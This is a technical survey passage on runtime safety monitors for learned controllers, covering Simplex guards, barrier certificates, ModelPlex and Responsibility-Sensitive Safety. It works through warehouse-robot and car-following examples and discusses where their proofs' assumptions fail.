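Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, state the guarantee precisely. It needs three definitions:

- A state is recoverable if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on, with no time limit. The recoverable set contains all such states.
- The check period is the time between one check by the guard and the next.
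- The switching condition is met if the system, under the learned component's control, might become unsafe or unrecoverable before the next check.

The proof then works by induction:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. At each check, the guard calculates which states the system could reach during the next check period. If it would stay safe throughout and be recoverable at the end, the learned component keeps control. The system is therefore still recoverable at the next check.
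3. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The system is in a recoverable state at that moment, so the backup can keep it safe.

The proof does not depend on how the learned component chooses its commands, so it applies equally to a well-trained network, a badly trained one and a random number generator. This partly answers the objection of Terrosi and colleagues that coverage depends on the component. As long as the proof's premises hold, coverage of the hazard in the rule is 100% for any component, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

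### A warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot travels towards a shelf at its top speed of 2 metres per second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The robot covers 0.4 metres during the delay and 2 metres while braking, so at this speed a state is recoverable if the gap is at least 2.4 metres.

If the guard checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the guard must switch to the backup whenever the gap is less than 2.6 metres. At 2.7 metres, the learned component keeps control, because the gap will still be 2.5 metres at the next check. At 2.5 metres, the guard switches, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the shelf. If the guard checked only twice a second, it would have to switch at 3.4 metres.

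These figures assume that the robot cannot exceed 2 metres per second. If the learned component could keep accelerating the robot at 1 metre per second squared until the brakes responded, the robot would reach 2.3 metres per second and the required gap would grow to about 3.3 metres. The guard can reduce some of this extra gap by using the component's current command in its calculation, if that command cannot change before the next check.

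A robot that is 1 metre from the shelf and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not yet crashed, but no command can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such states from safe ones. A guard that only checked for contact with the shelf could not distinguish them.

Few machines have a recoverable set that fits in one formula. Yang and colleagues note that the computation needed to explore all possible states tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They instead use a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level separates unsafe states from those the backup can keep safe. A numerical solver finds the function, and a separate logic solver checks it because the numerical solver can make rounding errors. Another method simulates the backup during operation. The guard predicts the next state,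 simulates the backup from there, and leaves the component in control only if the simulated machine reaches a place where it can safely remain. For the robot, that means standing still. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path.

### When a premise fails

The guarantee has four main premises: the guard knows the true state, disturbances stay within known limits, the backup works as verified, and the switch happens on time. The table shows how fast the robot would hit the shelf if one premise failed and the backup took over at the last moment the rule allows.

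| Premise | Example of failure | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state estimate | Scanner overstates the gap by 0.3 m | 0.8 m/s |
| Correct state estimate | Scanner does not register the shelf | 2 m/s |
| Bounded disturbance | Wet floor cuts braking to 0.7 m/s² | 1.1 m/s |
| Verified backup | Software fault leaves the brakes off | 2 m/s |
| Timely switch | Guard switches 0.2 s late | 0.9 m/s |

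Engineers can allow for small errors by adding a margin to the rule. If they know that the scanner is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, they add 0.3 metres. If they plan for a wet floor, the switching distance rises from 2.6 to about 3.5 metres. Each margin makes the rule less permissive, and none helps if the real error exceeds the assumed limit. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres in the time the robot takes to stop, so a rule written for shelves does not protect people. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates the uncertainty during operation and can trigger a switch before the usual boundary is reached. Its backup controller also tolerates some physical failures.

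A stable backup controller can still be too slow. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex Architecture*, a 2026 paper on designing backup controllers, argues that a controller suits Simplex only if its design ensures that it recovers the system in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe how to use even an unverified backup. The guard stores the last recovery path it has checked in simulation, and the machine follows that path if the backup fails to produce a new one. The proof then depends on the simulation being correct, rather than the backup's software.

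The learned component and the guard share a computer, so a faulty program may use more processor time than expected and delay the guard's check. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety unit higher priority or measuring how much processor time the other programs use. Sha's 2008 paper adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware. The 1995 design could tolerate the failure of one computer only in a three-computer version, where two computers could vote to remove the one in control.

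An accurate state estimate is the hardest premise to satisfy. Sha and colleagues explicitly assumed that the machine's state was observable. That is reasonable for a pendulum, whose angle a sensor can measure directly, but much less so for the positions of every person and forklift in a warehouse. Suppose the robot detects obstacles only with a camera network, and the stopping rule uses the distance that network reports. If the network misses a forklift, the guard receives data showing an empty aisle. The data satisfy the rule, so the learned component keeps control and the robot drives into the forklift at full speed. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees safety only when the state estimate is accurate.

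The proof removes nearly all need to trust the network to avoid collisions if the network only chooses the path and a verified sensor measures the gap, but almost none if the network also measures the gap. Giving the guard a separate laser scanner helps, but the proof cannot show how often the scanner and the camera miss the same object.

### Checking the premises during operation

Some premises can be checked while the machine runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) notes that every model deviates from the real world, so a proof about a model applies to a machine only when the machine fits the model. The paper presents a method for generating a monitor that tests this fit.

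*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) explains how to derive a monitor from a safety proof. Engineers first write a model that contains the permitted control decisions and the equations of motion, then prove that every run of the model from an allowed starting state is safe. A theorem prover converts the model into arithmetic conditions relating one state to the next. While the system runs, the monitor checks whether two successive measurements satisfy these conditions. If they do, the model could have produced the same step, so the safety proof covers the new state. Most of the computation happens in advance, leaving only the arithmetic to evaluate during operation.

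In the warehouse robot's model, braking must reduce the speed by at least 0.1 metres per second in each tenth of a second. On the wet floor the speed drops by only 0.07, so the condition fails at the first check after the brakes engage. An ordinary Simplex guard that checked only the gap would not detect the weaker braking. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a main difference from Simplex is that ModelPlex monitors check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the control decisions, and come with a proof of their own correctness.

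A monitor may still detect a problem too late. It can reject a bad command before the robot carries it out, but it cannot detect a slippery floor until the robot has started to brake. If the robot starts braking on such a floor 2.4 metres from the shelf, it still hits the shelf at about 1.1 metres per second. To avoid this, the robot would have to test its brakes while it still had room to slow down.

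The check also depends on the measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state. Such a monitor can allow for limited uncertainty about an obstacle's position, but an obstacle missing from both the model and the measurements would not trigger it.

A proof about a model may also fail to hold for the real system if the software that implements the model contains a mistake. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by generating the executable controller from the verified model, with proofs linking the two. The proofs still assume that the model describes the physical surroundings faithfully, and verified monitors check this assumption during operation. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues tried the controller on ordinary robot hardware. Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks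 the checker in all such systems, and *VeriPhy* offers a practical answer by using one theorem prover to verify the core of another.

### A second backup for when the first one's assumptions fail

When the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the machine needs a recovery action that does not rely on that assumption. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) proves the safety of a "layered" Simplex design with two backups. The first backup needs stronger assumptions, and when those fail, the second takes over, though it achieves less.

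Their example is a car that must cross traffic lanes and stop at a chosen place on the roadside. The first backup guarantees that the car will reach that place without a collision if the surrounding vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the second backup takes over and only avoids collisions, without trying to reach the stopping place. The switching conditions come from RSS.

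A statement in this logic means that if a condition P holds at the start and an assumption A holds throughout, then a driving program α finishes, a goal Q holds at the end, and a guarantee G holds throughout. In the roadside example, A includes the constant speed of the other vehicles, Q is stopping at the right place, and G is the absence of collisions. Separate rules cover cases where A holds throughout and cases where it fails partway. Engineers can therefore prove each backup safe on its own and combine the proofs, without modelling the learned driver. In experiments with an implementation, the car stayed safe and reached its goal when possible.

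The claim by Eberhart and colleagues that controllers with logical proofs never go wrong is true only within the model. The second backup still assumes that other vehicles brake no harder than a set limit and that the car measures their positions and speeds correctly. A second layer means the guarantee lapses in fewer situations, but both layers would fail if perception missed a vehicle.

### Correcting a command gradually

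Switching to full braking is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues point out that repeated switching can wear out equipment and may be unpleasant for passengers. A control barrier function lets the monitor correct the learned component's command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing the component.

The function h is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The monitor permits only commands that satisfy

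rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at the edge and increases with h. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. Among the permitted commands, the monitor chooses the one closest to the learned component's command. For a machine with several controls, such as steering and braking, it solves a small optimization problem at every step.

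For the warehouse robot, ignoring delays, a suitable function is

h = 2 × gap − speed².

The gap alone would not work, because braking changes the speed immediately but the gap only later. If u is the robot's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −2 × speed × (1 + u). With the simple choice α(h) = h, the rule becomes

u ≤ h / (2 × speed) − 1.

At 2 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

| Gap to the shelf | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
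|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 8 | 1 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 4 m | 4 | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 3 m | 2 | −0.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex switch with the same assumptions would not intervene until 2 metres and would then brake fully. The gradual method intervenes earlier, and Hobbs and colleagues found it slightly more conservative than switching in simulations of the same stopping problem. Designers can adjust this through α, since a steeper function delays the intervention and makes it sharper.

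The method needs the same state estimate and knowledge of the brakes as Simplex. A robust version requires the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a known range, so it again intervenes earlier. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend keeping a backup controller in case the optimization finds no permitted command. The hardest step is finding h, because the condition must be achievable from every state in the safe set.

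### Learned certificates and statistical guarantees

When a system is too complex for engineers to derive a barrier by hand, they can train a neural network to act as one. The safety argument then relies on a learned component. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check a learned barrier during operation.

Their certificate, B, covers a system with random disturbances under a fixed controller. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. A starting value of 0.02, for example, means at least a 98% chance of staying safe. A learned B may rise on average in states the training data did not cover, or after the environment changes.

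The monitor tests that condition by keeping a score that works like a gambler's winnings. The score starts at 1, and at each step the monitor chooses a stake using only past observations. It then multiplies the score by

1 + stake × change in B.

With a stake of 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the score by 1.1, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, the score cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the run lasts. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run.

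Cao and colleagues tested this bound on two simulated systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. The highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. On two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states. With a simpler test, which compared B with its starting value, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from only about 20% of the starting states.

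This guarantee requires less than the Simplex proof because the monitor needs no model of how the system moves, but it is also weaker. A Simplex proof rules out every accident of the specified kind while its premises hold. The statistical bound limits only alarms raised while the certificate is valid and does not limit missed dangers.

The 5% limit also applies to each run separately. A robot that made 1,000 runs a day could average 50 false alarms a day without exceeding it. Engineers could keep the chance of any false alarm in those 1,000 runs below 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000, but the monitor would then need much more evidence before it reacted.

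An alarm means that the certificate is probably wrong, not necessarily that danger is imminent. In one of the two systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none left the safe set. Those alarms were correct about the certificate, but stopping the machine would have been unnecessary. In the other system, without intervention, 43% of runs left the safe set. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%, a coverage of about 47%.

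Cao and colleagues also used the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large learned model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a force pushing the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms locked the joints, the arm left in 19, a coverage of 77%. For this result, they lowered the threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although there were no alarms in fault-free runs. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some of the missed runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm.

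## Proofs for formal driving rules: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A single inequality could protect the warehouse robot because shelves do not move. Other drivers brake, change lanes and pull out of side roads, so a proof about a car also needs assumptions about what they will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model of careful driving, supplies these assumptions. Its recovery action is usually to brake.

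### From a legal duty to five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other vehicles on all sides. If those vehicles close in, the car cannot prevent a crash, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers, without trying to guarantee that it will never be in a crash.

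They take their standard from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Under its duty of care, people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. A driver has to allow for what other people might reasonably do, but not for everything that is physically possible. Courts and custom decide what is reasonable. RSS replaces their judgement with numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, and builds its formulas on five informal rules:

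- Do not run into the car ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The formal rules have to agree with human judgement about who drove carefully. They also have to allow fairly assertive driving, because a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic. Finally, engineers must be able to verify them. Verification would be very hard if a harmless-looking action could commit the car to causing a crash much later, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to suit a proof by induction.

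### The safe following distance

Take two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car brakes hard without warning. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating when this happens and continues to accelerate until its brakes respond. The smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)),

where

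- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the response time of the rear car;
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- b₁ is the braking rate that the rear car undertakes to reach or exceed;
- b₂ is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car needs.

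Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared while responding. Suppose also that the rear car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car brakes at no more than 8. The rear car covers about 15 metres while responding, reaches 31.5 metres per second, and then needs 124 metres to brake. The front car can stop in 56 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 83 metres.

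Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b₂. As long as the gap is safe, the learned component can accelerate or brake freely within the car's limits.

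### The proof, and why cars can be checked in pairs

The proof has two parts. The first shows that d is large enough. It assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car (b₁ < b₂). If the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero at the end.

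The second part is an induction from one safe moment to the next. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, because the gap would have to become unsafe first. When it does become unsafe, the rear car makes the proper response, and the first part of the proof rules out a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe. Either way, the cars reach another safe moment without a crash, and the argument repeats. A Simplex proof has the same structure. Hasuo (2022) matches the two in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, with the switch checking the distance and the backup controller carrying out the proper response.

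The guard can check each nearby vehicle separately, because each proper response only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration. It then applies the strictest limit. If one vehicle requires the car to brake and another allows it to hold its speed, braking satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this approach would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. A car between a braking vehicle and a speeding one would then have to brake and accelerate at once. The guard would have to consider all the vehicles together, and the proof would no longer work.

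### Choosing the parameters

The required gap depends heavily on the numbers put into the formula. The table keeps both cars at 30 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before.

| Own braking (m/s²) | Hardest braking expected from the front car (m/s²) | Required gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| 6 | 8 | 42 m | 1.4 s |
| 8 | 8 | 21 m | 0.7 s |
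| 4 | 10 | 94 m | 3.1 s |
| 4 | No limit | 139 m | 4.6 s |

Raising the rear car's required braking from 4 to 8 m/s² reduces the gap from 83 metres to 21 and makes the monitor much more permissive. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane could carry about 4,200 cars an hour instead of 1,200. But the rear car would then have to brake almost as hard as it can on a dry road whenever the gap became unsafe. If worn tyres limited it to 5 m/s² and the front car braked at 8 m/s², it would hit the front car from 21 metres behind at a relative speed of about 12 metres per second.

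Hasuo describes b₁ as the hardest comfortable braking, while Koopman, Osyk and Weast describe it as the car's minimum braking capability. The proof works for both, as long as the car achieves the chosen rate. A comfortable rate leaves some braking in reserve but requires a longer gap.

The last row of the table treats the front car as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, since they determine what one driver may assume about another. German traffic regulations already require a driver to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a large language model, turns this requirement into nearly the same formula as RSS, but assumes that the rear car does not accelerate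 during the response time. With the numbers in the first row, that version requires 71 metres instead of 83.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test situations, attributes the caution in RSS to the response time and the braking assumptions. In the first row, the unequal braking rates account for 62 of the 83 metres and the response time for the other 21. With no response delay and equal braking rates, two cars at the same speed could in theory drive with no gap between them.

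Each additional tenth of a second of response time adds about 5.5 metres to the required 83 metres. This becomes a problem when a car sends some of its driving computations to a remote computer over a wireless link. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) gives RSS separate response times for on-board and remote software. The car may use the remote software only if the traffic situation would still be safe with the longer delay. If the link adds 0.2 seconds, a car in the first row needs 94 metres, so at 90 metres it has to return to its on-board software.

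### A crash halfway through braking

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a case that the distance formula does not cover. The rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s² after a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it does not accelerate. The front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². The rear car needs 65 metres to stop and the front car needs 66.7, so the formula returns a minimum safe distance of zero. Even if the cars started almost touching, the rear car would come to rest behind the front car's stopping point.

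To get there, however, the rear car would have to pass through the front car. In the first half-second, the gap shrinks by 5.4 metres. The rear car is then 11.5 metres per second faster, and the gap shrinks by another 11 metres before the speeds are equal. The cars therefore crash if the initial gap is less than about 16.4 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, they collide about one second after the front car starts to brake, at a relative speed of nearly 9 metres per second.

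Because the required distance is zero, the monitor's guard would not trip at any gap. If the front car held its speed and the learned component failed to slow the rear car, the rear car would hit it at a relative speed of 10 metres per second without any intervention.

The original proof avoids this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, but it appears only in the proof, not in the definition of the safe distance that an engineer would implement. The 2017 paper even suggests a higher braking rate for robotic cars, because they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. That advice is safe if the rear car assumes that every vehicle ahead has excellent brakes, but dangerous if the guard also estimates each vehicle's brakes, for example to follow a heavily loaded lorry more closely.

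Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by calculating how much the gap shrinks before the speeds are equal:

shrinkage = (v₁ − v₂)ρ + ½(a + b₂)ρ² + (v₁ − v₂ + (a + b₂)ρ)² / (2(b₁ − b₂)).

The required gap is the larger of this figure and the original d. They apply the correction when the rear car has the better brakes and is still faster at the end of the response time. The correction is valid only if the front car is also still moving when the speeds become equal, a condition they do not state. Without this condition, the calculated gap can be far too large. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the rear car brakes at 8.1 metres per second squared and the front car at 8, and the response time and acceleration are the same as before. The cars need a gap of about 20 metres, but the corrected formula gives 153.

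### Oncoming, sideways and hidden traffic

When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to brake. The safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each car covers during its response time. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side is expected to brake harder than the one in its proper lane. If both are travelling at 15 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the other at 3, they need about 95 metres between them.

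The sideways rule uses the same kind of calculation. Each car might drift towards the other throughout the response time before it corrects its course. If each car is drifting towards the other at 0.5 metres per second, can accelerate sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared and brakes at 0.8, the required space is 1 metre. RSS adds a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

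Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so they must stop drifting together if they get too close sideways. Cars following one another in a lane are already too close sideways, so the rear car must brake when it gets too close to the one ahead. If the other driver does not respond properly, the car must also try to avoid a collision by braking or swerving, as long as this does not break the rules towards anyone else.

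At junctions, RSS gives one route priority. A car on the other route must be able to stop before it enters the shared area, and the car with priority may then drive normally. A driver with priority must still avoid a collision where possible. For example, if a car has jumped the lights and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light and enough room must brake. RSS also assigns routes and priorities to pedestrians. A pedestrian standing in a residential street needs a clear space with a radius of 50 centimetres, assuming a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared.

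RSS also requires the car to allow for traffic it cannot see. The car must treat every hidden place as one that may contain another road user, but only one moving at a reasonable speed, with limits that depend on the road. Without such limits, the car could never pull out of a side road where buildings block its view. It must also consider whether others can see it.

These rules require much more from perception than the warehouse robot's rule did. The guard needs data on which lane each vehicle is in, whose route has priority, what colour the light is, and which parts of the scene are out of sight. Learned components usually supply much of this data, so, as with the warehouse robot, the proof reduces the need to trust the planner far more than the need to trust perception. Mobileye uses its separate argument about redundant subsystems to support sensing.

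### Friction, slope and measurement error

A car cannot brake harder than its tyres grip. On a level road, the limit is the friction coefficient multiplied by the acceleration of gravity. On packed snow, where the coefficient is typically 0.3, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second squared, and a 10% downhill slope reduces it to about 2. With a coefficient of 0.1, as on ice, the same slope cancels the braking, so no following distance is long enough.

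Koopman and colleagues add that some tyres have friction coefficients above 1, so a strict proof cannot assume a limit on the front car's braking without restricting its tyres. The front car's brakes may also be better than expected because the owner has upgraded them, while the rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Knowing the average road conditions does not help much, since the front car might brake on a cleared strip while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

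Cornering also uses grip. *VLM-CASE* (2026) accounts for this in a version of the sideways rule that keeps a car inside its lane. The rule assumes that the car may drift during its response time and then correct its course with the grip left over from braking. A car that drifts at 1 metre per second, responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared moves about 37 centimetres sideways on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 62 centimetres on packed snow. *VLM-CASE* adapts its safety limits to the surroundings with a vision-language model, a learned system that interprets images and text. If that model overestimates the grip, the rule will allow a manoeuvre that the tyres cannot perform.

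Errors in measured speed have a large effect. In the 83-metre example, a guard that overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second accepts a gap of 75 metres. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rules allow, the rear car hits it at almost 8 metres per second. Engineers can add a margin for errors of this size, but Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance of a series of extreme readings, so measurement noise rules out a perfect proof for a real vehicle.

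Using one set of cautious parameters for all conditions would make the car useless. The table shows some of the following distances Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared).

| Rear car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695 m |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338 m |
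| 0.3–0.4 g | 100 m |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 52 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 41 m |

A gap of 695 metres would be unacceptable on a dry summer day, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs. One might cover speeds of 54 to 56 miles per hour on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove RSS safe in each region for the worst values that can occur there. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and uses the matching parameters. If it detects that it is outside every region, it switches to a defensive mode and usually stops.

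The car can also change region on indirect evidence. It might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow. A separate region is useful only if the car can detect when it applies, so the car may need to test its brakes from time to time.

This arrangement keeps probability out of the proofs and confines it to the choice of region. That is an improvement because engineers can test the choice separately, but the arrangement can still fail badly. If a learned weather classifier reports a dry road when the tyres are on ice, the car follows at 41 metres when it needs 695, even though every proof remains valid. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported this work and employed one of its three authors, so the criticism came partly from inside the project.

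### Proofs checked by machine

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and readers of a handwritten proof can overlook gaps like the missing condition on braking. Strauss and Mitsch repeated part of the work in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the following-distance rule prevents collisions between two cars travelling in the same direction, and that a corresponding rule prevents collisions between two cars approaching each other. Their model for following cars includes the explicit condition that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car.

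The first proof relies on a property that remains true after every step: if both cars braked now, the rear one at b₁ and the front one at b₂, the rear car would stop behind the front car. The proof for oncoming cars uses a similar property, but Strauss and Mitsch simplify the 2017 rule slightly by giving both cars the same minimum braking rate.

They also proved that the distances are minimal. If the cars start even slightly closer than the formula requires, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. A shorter safe distance therefore requires different assumptions, such as better brakes or a faster response.

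Proving the sideways rule remains an open problem. The proof for forward and reverse travel can treat the two directions separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse. That approach doesn't carry over to sideways motion, since a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between. Including friction would also make the proofs considerably harder, because the equations of motion would no longer have simple solutions.

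Strauss and Mitsch then derived controllers from the proven model and translated them into Python, with a proof that the translation preserves safety. The proof does not account for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They also tested a deliberately faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor flagged the mistake early enough that braking could have prevented the crash.

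*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same prover to a car with a neural controller on a single-lane road. It proves that the car never hits the other vehicle, provided it starts in a state from which a fallback manoeuvre can still stop it in time.

A group led by Ichiro Hasuo at Japan's National Institute of Informatics has concentrated on a different weakness, the need for a separate rule and proof for each driving scenario. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) introduces a logic in which engineers prove rules for small parts of a manoeuvre and then combine them. The combined rule can also guarantee that the car reaches its goal. Eberhart and colleagues built their two-backup design on this work. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) reports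 on another method for deriving such rules, in which engineers gradually add the complications of a scenario.

In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) automated part of the derivation for a car in left-hand traffic that turns right across the path of an oncoming vehicle. Their program worked backwards from the states in which both vehicles would be in the area their paths share, and found a condition under which the turning car can safely respond by braking as hard as possible. The program needed a couple of minutes and a few simple hints from the researchers.

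They checked the condition in 2,916 simulated starting positions, each with eight different behaviours by the oncoming driver. None of the 2,296 starts that satisfied the condition led to a crash. Of the 620 that did not, 558 led to at least one crash and 62 to none, so the condition rejected under 3% of the starts that led to no crash. The simulator and the proof make the same assumptions about drivers, including that the oncoming driver brakes within 0.3 seconds of seeing a car in the way. The results therefore test the derivation and how permissive the condition is, but not whether real drivers behave as assumed.

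A single junction manoeuvre needed its own paper, and no one has a complete list of scenarios. Hasuo regards RSS inside a Simplex design as a practical compromise. The monitor protects the car wherever a proven rule exists, and elsewhere the car relies on the learned component. It therefore depends most on that component in unusual scenarios, where the training data are also likely to be thinnest. A rule used in the wrong scenario does not protect the car either. Haydon and colleagues mention a simulated car that drove dangerously at a junction because its RSS software essentially implemented only the following-distance rule.

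### "Not to blame" and "no crash"

Haydon and colleagues separate the safety claim of RSS into a theorem that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules, and an assumption that everyone does. A mathematical proof can establish the theorem but not the assumption, which depends on how other road users behave.

When it is false, the theorem no longer rules out a crash, but a driver who made the proper response is still not responsible for the accident. Three examples show the difference between ruling out a crash and not being responsible for one.

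In the first case, the rear car follows at the required 83 metres, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the expected 8 m/s². The front car's stopping distance is 11 metres shorter than the formula allows for, and the rear car hits it at about 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h) despite obeying RSS throughout.

In the second case, the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. A car following at 21 metres, with the strong brakes from the earlier table, needs 77 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car if it cannot swerve. Under RSS, the following car is not responsible, because it may assume that the vehicle ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved did not keep that distance but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such an accident may have no clear culprit.

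In the third case, a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps into the road when the car is too close to stop. Under RSS, the car is not responsible and may approach the crossing at normal speed.

Society may well accept these outcomes, and human drivers rely on similar assumptions every day. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. Cars could not move at all without some permission of this kind, but it affects how to interpret claims about coverage. If engineers count only the crashes for which the car is responsible under RSS, a correctly working monitor has 100% coverage almost by definition. That figure excludes crashes in which another driver brakes harder than RSS assumes, even though these can also harm the passengers. A safety case therefore also needs data on how often other road users exceed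 the assumed limits, which no proof can provide.

Hasuo doubts that RSS will ever eliminate accidents, and sees clear responsibility as a benefit in itself. Manufacturers currently face unpredictable liabilities, and compliance with a mathematical rule would be strong evidence that their car acted responsibly. This legal and commercial benefit is a good reason for the industry to adopt RSS, but it is weak evidence of how many people the monitor protects.

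Researchers do not always use RSS as the main standard for assigning responsibility after a simulated crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a crash with the other vehicle's path unchanged and a reference driver in place of the tested car. Its main reference driver follows a model that brakes gradually as the danger grows, which is closer to human braking than a switch between safe and unsafe. RSS is one of two additional checks on whether the verdict depends on the choice of reference.

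### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

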